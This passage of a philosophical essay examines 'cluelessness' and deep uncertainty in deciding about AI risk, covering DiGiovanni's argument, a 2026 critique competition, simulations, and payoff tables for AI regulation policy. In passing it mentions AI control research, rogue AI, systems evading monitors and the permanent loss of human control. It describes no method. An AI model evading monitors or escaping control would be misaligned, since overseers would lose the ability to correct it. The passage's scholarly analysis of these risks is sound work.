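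DiGiovanni says that the ranges are arbitrary, and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ones. But the conclusion depends as much on the bottom of each range as on the top, and not everyone accepts the bottom. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable credal set includes a distribution on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

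DiGiovanni gives two reasons for including such pessimistic distributions. First, the hypotheses we have thought of may be a biased sample. People who like to act may think more readily of ways an intervention could help, while cautious people may notice ways it could go wrong. Second, dividing the possibilities into more detailed categories doesn't remove the vagueness. Suppose we are deciding whether to campaign for the welfare of digital minds. We can divide the future according to how hard sentience is to detect, how much sympathy the public has for AI and how cooperative AI systems are. Within each category, we would still have to weigh preventing terrible mistreatment against the risk of weakening human control.

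Both reasons justify a wider range than most advocates of AI safety use. Whether the range should include zero is a separate judgement. The possibility of bias doesn't settle it, because a real bias could still be too small to reverse a comparison.

*A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* objects to an earlier step. It argues that a number is a utility because of how it combines with probabilities to produce choices, so DiGiovanni can't keep the utilities and discard the probabilities. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. As Maskin pointed out about rules for ignorance, we can measure utilities through lotteries with known odds, and someone can have preferences among those lotteries without assigning any probabilities to the long-term effects of AI research.

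### Why the unknowns might not cancel

It is natural to assume that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves's *Cluelessness* explains when this assumption works and when it doesn't.

Helping an old lady across the road delays both of you by a few seconds, which in turn delays other people. A delay of seconds is enough to change which child a couple conceives, and everything that child does follows partly from your decision. These effects probably matter more than the help did, and they don't fade with time. They also don't actually cancel out. If each of 10,000 effects adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total will typically end up about 80 units from zero, and that distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

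The unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady cancel out in expectation. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal credence, they make no difference to the comparison between helping and not helping. Greaves recognizes that the principle of indifference can't hold without restrictions, but thinks some restricted version must apply to stories that are exact counterparts.

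Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and contrasts it with a "complex" kind. In complex cases, we have some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action are systematically better than another's, some reason to think that they are systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives at low cost, but they also affect the size of the population, both directly and by changing how many children people choose to have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and these arguments are not symmetric. No plausible principle requires us to give a claim a credence of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

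Proposals to pause AI development have the same structure. A pause might give safety research time to catch up. Or it might come while AI systems are still too different from the dangerous ones for the research to be much use, and let careless developers continue while careful ones stop. These arguments rest on different facts about research, politics and computing, so they need not balance.

Both of these are cases of incomplete and conflicting evidence. DiGiovanni accepts this, and says that we are clueless because our information is ambiguous, not because we have none. So even the strongest current argument for deep ignorance about AI describes partial ignorance, with expected values that range from negative to positive. The software agent was in the same position when partial information left it undecided. Unawareness matters because it widens the range of expected values.

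### Going with a best guess

Greaves mentions a sceptical view that cluelessness is no special problem, because each of us simply settles on some credences and maximises expected value. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, defends a similar view. He argues that every decision is a bet, including a decision to wait, so we have to turn our uncertainty into a choice as best we can.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, replies that having to choose doesn't show what the choice should be based on. Someone who has studied the arguments about a pause in AI development might say, if forced to guess, that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. That person could still think the guess too arbitrary to act on, and choose for some other reason. DiGiovanni imagines that an open letter calling for a pause goes from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000. This small piece of evidence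 should lead someone who was indifferent between pausing and not pausing to favor a pause, but it probably shouldn't do so for someone who couldn't compare the two options.

This is right about what a forced choice reveals, as we saw with Savage's theorem, but it doesn't show that the guess is worthless. A guess that contains any information is a better guide than a coin toss.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats cluelessness as having fragile credences, meaning ones that further thought or evidence could easily change. Lewis defends acting on such credences on the grounds that people do better than chance at hard questions in geopolitics, and that judging which actions are better uses similar skills. Suppose the better of two actions gains S, the worse one loses S, and our judgement picks the better one with probability r. Following our judgement has an expected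 value of (2r − 1)S. If r is 0.51, this is only 0.02S, but it is positive, and S may be enormous.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody has ever checked such judgements against total consequences. If the considerations that occur to us are skewed, r could be below one half, and with a range from 0.48 to 0.55 we still can't say whether to follow them. Lewis's argument is stronger for questions about what AI systems will do over the next year or two, because forecasters can build up a record on them. No such record exists for the value of everything that ever follows from a research grant, and none could exist in time to help.

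Another reply is that DiGiovanni's argument would prove too much. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out that we are unaware of many possibilities in everyday decisions too, yet nobody thinks we are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, and says we become clueless once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the argument with radical scepticism about the external world, which we can reject even if we can't refute it to the sceptic's satisfaction. According to *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, it is hard to believe that we can't justify even basic learning.

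*The Train to Arbitraryland* suggests a way to look for the supposed boundary between incomplete information and deep ignorance. The method starts with a button that is certain to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe, which anybody should press, and adds sources of doubt one at a time. If justified preferences become arbitrary at some point, we can ask whether a real decision about AI lies beyond that point. Nobody has yet done this for an actual AI policy, so the empirical premise that such decisions lie beyond it remains the least tested part of the argument.

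### The 2026 competition

In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (2026, *Announcing*) invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. They offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry that solved the problem or decisively moved the debate. In August, they reported that they had received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were DiGiovanni and two other researchers, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton.

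Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500. The essay asks us to imagine a claim X about which we are truly clueless, so that our credences in it run from below 0.01 to above 0.99. We have three ways to save lives:

| Option | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 100 | 0 |
| Bet against X | 0 | 100 |
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 |

Under the normative premise, we can't prefer either bet to saving one person for certain, because each bet does worse under some distribution. But choosing to save just one person looks plainly wrong. Like replacing the component in the earlier example, it is never the best option, and tossing a coin to choose between the two bets does better under every distribution, saving 50 people on average.

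Thornley concludes from it that, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't best under any distribution in our set, some random mixture of other actions beats it under all of them. A single such action would therefore refute the claim that no action is ever impartially preferable to another. Thornley suggests that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is one. To be best, it would have to be at least as good as giving $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to see how thinking about our present evidence could single out $5. The argument has a small gap, because the three amounts might tie. Thornley advises choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, such as the one behind our best guess. This rule is close to Levi's E-admissibility and shares its weakness of permitting a great deal.

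Clifton found the argument neat but wasn't much moved by it, because an action can be best under one distribution and terrible under another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view of the evidence, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another. Thornley's rule permits both. It therefore defeats the conclusion as DiGiovanni worded it, but offers little guidance on the choices that people who work on AI most want help with.

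Magnus Vinding, who shared second place and won $1,500, attacks the maximality rule itself. Suppose an action would at worst add a nanosecond of torture and at best prevent a lifetime of it for many people. Under maximality, we can't prefer it to doing nothing. A single dissenting distribution has a veto, however small its objection. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, proposes that one action can be better than another to a degree. If an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, runs from a negative number a to a positive number b, one simple measure of how much better it is would be

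(a + b) / (b − a),

which is the midpoint of the range divided by half its width. A range from −1 to 100 gives 0.98, and a range from −100 to 1 gives −0.98.

DiGiovanni illustrates cluelessness with AI control research, which might change the risk of rogue AI by anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 1 point. If a fall in that risk counts as the benefit, the formula gives (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, which favours the research on this one factor. But if the possible rise were 2 points instead of 1, the result would be zero, and DiGiovanni doubts that we know enough about either end of the range to say which is larger.

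Clifton raises a more technical problem with Vinding's comparison of actions by the midpoints of their ranges. Adding the same background consequence to two actions can reverse their ranking. The table gives the expected values of two actions under four distributions.

| | Expected values | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
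| Background | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A ranks above B until the background is included, and then the ranking reverses, although the background has nothing to do with the choice. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable when we care about the range of total outcomes, and that other graded rules might avoid it. The reversal is still a serious problem, because nearly everything in the universe is background to a decision about AI. The objection to maximality's veto still seems sound, and it doesn't depend on this formula.

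The other second prize went to an author writing as "Impartial Partially", for a defence of bracketing, which means basing decisions only on the consequences about which we aren't clueless. In the "bottom-up" version, we ask how each person would fare, set aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the rest. In the "top-down" version, we look for the largest group whose total welfare we can compare. The two versions conflict, for example, when an action clearly harms one person and has an unclear effect on every other individual, but clearly improves total welfare. Bottom-up bracketing then rejects the action, while top-down bracketing accepts it.

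Mogensen objected that the bottom-up verdict depends on how we pick people out. We could invent a name for whoever would do best if we rejected the action, and that person would have a clear complaint against accepting it. DiGiovanni thought the essay made a good case for the bottom-up version but doubted that it would guide action in practice. Bednets, for instance, seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others. For AI, bracketing would probably shift attention from the distant future to harms with identifiable victims, such as patients whom an automated system wrongly denies treatment.

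The judges saw promise in the winning essays but withheld the $50,000 prize, which remains open, because none had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because two of the three judges were assessing criticisms of their own work. DiGiovanni wrote the argument and credits Clifton with some of its key points.

### Learning by acting

*The Learning Trap*, another entry, tests the argument by simulation. The person who submitted it discloses that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and the code.

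In the first simulation, an agent has ten possible projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. It makes 500 choices and gets noisy feedback on whichever project it tries. The averages come from 300 runs:

| Agent | Average total |
|---|---|
| Single prior | 661 |
| Credal set, picks freely among undominated options | 670 |
| Credal set, takes the safe option unless a project is better under every prior | 0 |

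The last agent treated its inability to compare the options as a reason to stay put. It never acted in any run, so it learned nothing and lost everything it could have gained. The agent that picked freely had the same credal set and could not compare the options either, but it lost almost nothing, because its choices produced evidence that reduced its eleven undominated options to one.

A second simulation removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions whose values are equal and opposite, and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni's argument holds in such cases.

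The third model compares exploring an unfamiliar field with staying out of it. If the field is favourable, exploring gains 1 unit per step. If it is harmful, the agent loses 51 units, made up of damage worth 50 and one step's ordinary income, and then retreats. Over T steps, exploring is better if the probability that the field is favourable exceeds

51 / (T + 51).

This threshold is 0.34 for 100 steps and 0.09 for 500. An agent that knows only that the probability is between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore explore if it has 500 steps left, because exploring is better throughout that range.

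DiGiovanni replied below the essay that the argument never favoured inaction. If we can't compare acting with doing nothing, neither is better, and other moral reasons can decide. DiGiovanni added that learning about some new considerations doesn't mean learning about all those that could reverse the verdict, and that we don't know T. Not knowing T matters in this model. At a probability of 0.15, exploring is worthwhile only if T is at least 289, so an agent that thinks it might have 100 steps or 500 is undecided again. If the harm were 500 instead of 50, exploring would need a probability of about one half to be worthwhile, even with 500 steps.

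The simulations give us good reason to run experiments whose damage is limited and whose results we can observe, such as testing a monitoring method on a small system. Releasing a system that people might be unable to switch off is not an experiment of that kind.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments don't have to settle all of this, because they answer mainly to people who are alive now or soon will be, and can reasonably judge an AI law by its effects over years or decades. DiGiovanni's conclusion is about all consequences, however distant, so it doesn't apply directly to governments, though they face a milder version of the problem.

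AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may therefore entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the science, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated its advisory panel.

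The dilemma covers several kinds of missing evidence. AI developers have some of it but keep it to themselves, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes. A government can get that evidence by requiring disclosure. Other evidence doesn't exist yet but could, such as results from better tests. CADE reports that pre-release tests don't always predict how a system behaves in use. More tests of the same kind won't fix that, for much the same reason that a bigger sample with the same share of missing cases doesn't narrow Manski's limits.

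Evidence about systems that nobody has built is harder to get. According to the law firm Wiggin, the experts think progress might slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. People can study today's systems and the trend so far, but this evidence is indirect, and the three paths could call for different policies.

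### Whether rough probabilities help

How much this matters depends on the payoffs, as it did for the software agent. Suppose a government can carry on as now, restrict AI development immediately, or prepare by testing for dangerous capabilities and having restrictions ready in case the tests find any. The figures are invented.

| Option | No serious danger | Serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | −100 |
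| Prepare | −1 | −41 |
| Restrict now | −20 | −20 |

Preparing always brings a loss of 1. If the danger is real, the tests detect it 80 per cent of the time, and restricting late then adds a loss of 25. The other 20 per cent of the time, the full loss of 100 follows. The expected loss when the danger is real is therefore 1 + 20 + 20 = 41. If q is the probability of serious danger, the expected value of preparing is −1 − 40q. Preparing is better than carrying on when q is above 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent, and better than restricting now when q is below 47.5 per cent.

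An estimate of "somewhere between 3 and 40 per cent" would therefore settle the choice. The best argument for using rough probabilities is that they only have to fall on the right side of a threshold.

Expert estimates may not even show whether the risk is above or below the 1.7 per cent threshold. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong records on other questions. These figures predate ChatGPT and concern only extinction, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

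The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Like Knight's manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, people making these estimates have no class of similar cases to count. They also have no well-tested theory to reason from, so they have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that we can't check anybody's skill at forecasting events this rare, because a good record on elections is little evidence that a forecaster can distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

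Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can validate the difference between 0.38 and 3 per cent, but this doesn't show that policy can do without any judgement of the probability. They oppose strong restrictions on AI development, and in the table above that position makes sense only if q is below some limit. They could defend it through the payoffs instead, and partly do, by arguing that attempts to restrict access to AI are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. If restricting now were worth −60 when the danger is real, and still −20 when it isn't, preparing would be better at every value of q. The dispute would then be about how well restrictions work, and other technologies provide at least some evidence on that.

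Part of the disagreement is about how people should express uncertainty. In a 2023 essay on "Knightian norms", Ngo observed that some people report the credence their own model gives them, while others state only what they can defend after allowing for flaws in the model and for things they may have missed. The second group hears "a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe" as false precision, and the first hears a refusal to give a number as complacency. Ngo advised people worried about AI risk to make claims that listeners can assess whatever they think about this kind of uncertainty. For example, a sceptical official can examine a description of how a system might evade its monitors and of a test that would reveal it, but can't do the same with a bare figure of 30 per cent.

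### Measures that don't depend on one forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and worthwhile even if the extreme risk is negligible. In the table, preparing doesn't meet that standard because it loses 1 if there is no serious danger. If it included a system for reporting AI incidents, which would also catch ordinary faults, it would bring an added benefit of 2 whether or not there was serious danger. Preparing would then be worth 1 − 40q, which is better than carrying on at every value of q, so choosing between those two would not require a forecast. Restricting now would still be better than preparing when q is above 52.5 per cent. A measure can therefore be better than doing nothing at every probability and still be inadequate at some of them, so people who think catastrophe likely can consistently ask for more.

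The case for incident reporting, disclosure and better tests is therefore strong, because they cost little and improve later decisions. They do carry some risk, since a company that passes a poor test may become more careless, as DiGiovanni feared with AI control. But a government can watch for this over a few years, which nobody can do for effects on the distant future.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main proposal is resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, for example through stronger computer security and better preparation for pandemics. CADE's summary likewise describes layered safeguards combined with measures that make society more resilient. Resilience is the most promising response to unawareness, because a hospital that can keep running without its computers is better protected against both foreseen and unforeseen attacks. But resilience works only if enough people and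 institutions survive to recover. It does much less against the permanent loss of human control, so someone who assigns that a substantial probability can't rely on resilience alone.

A statement on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, also highlights "if-then" commitments, in which a developer or government decides in advance what it will do if a test finds a particular dangerous capability. The "prepare" option works this way, and its value depends heavily on how often the tests detect real danger. If they did so 20 per cent of the time instead of 80, preparing would be worth −86 in the right-hand column and would be the best option only when q was between about 7 and 22 per cent, instead of between 1.7 and 47.5.

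Such a commitment also covers only the capabilities someone has thought to test for, and it needs enough time between the warning and the harm. If AI progress accelerates, that could be less time than it takes to pass a law. A government that plans to wait for evidence should therefore decide in advance who may order a restriction and on what grounds.
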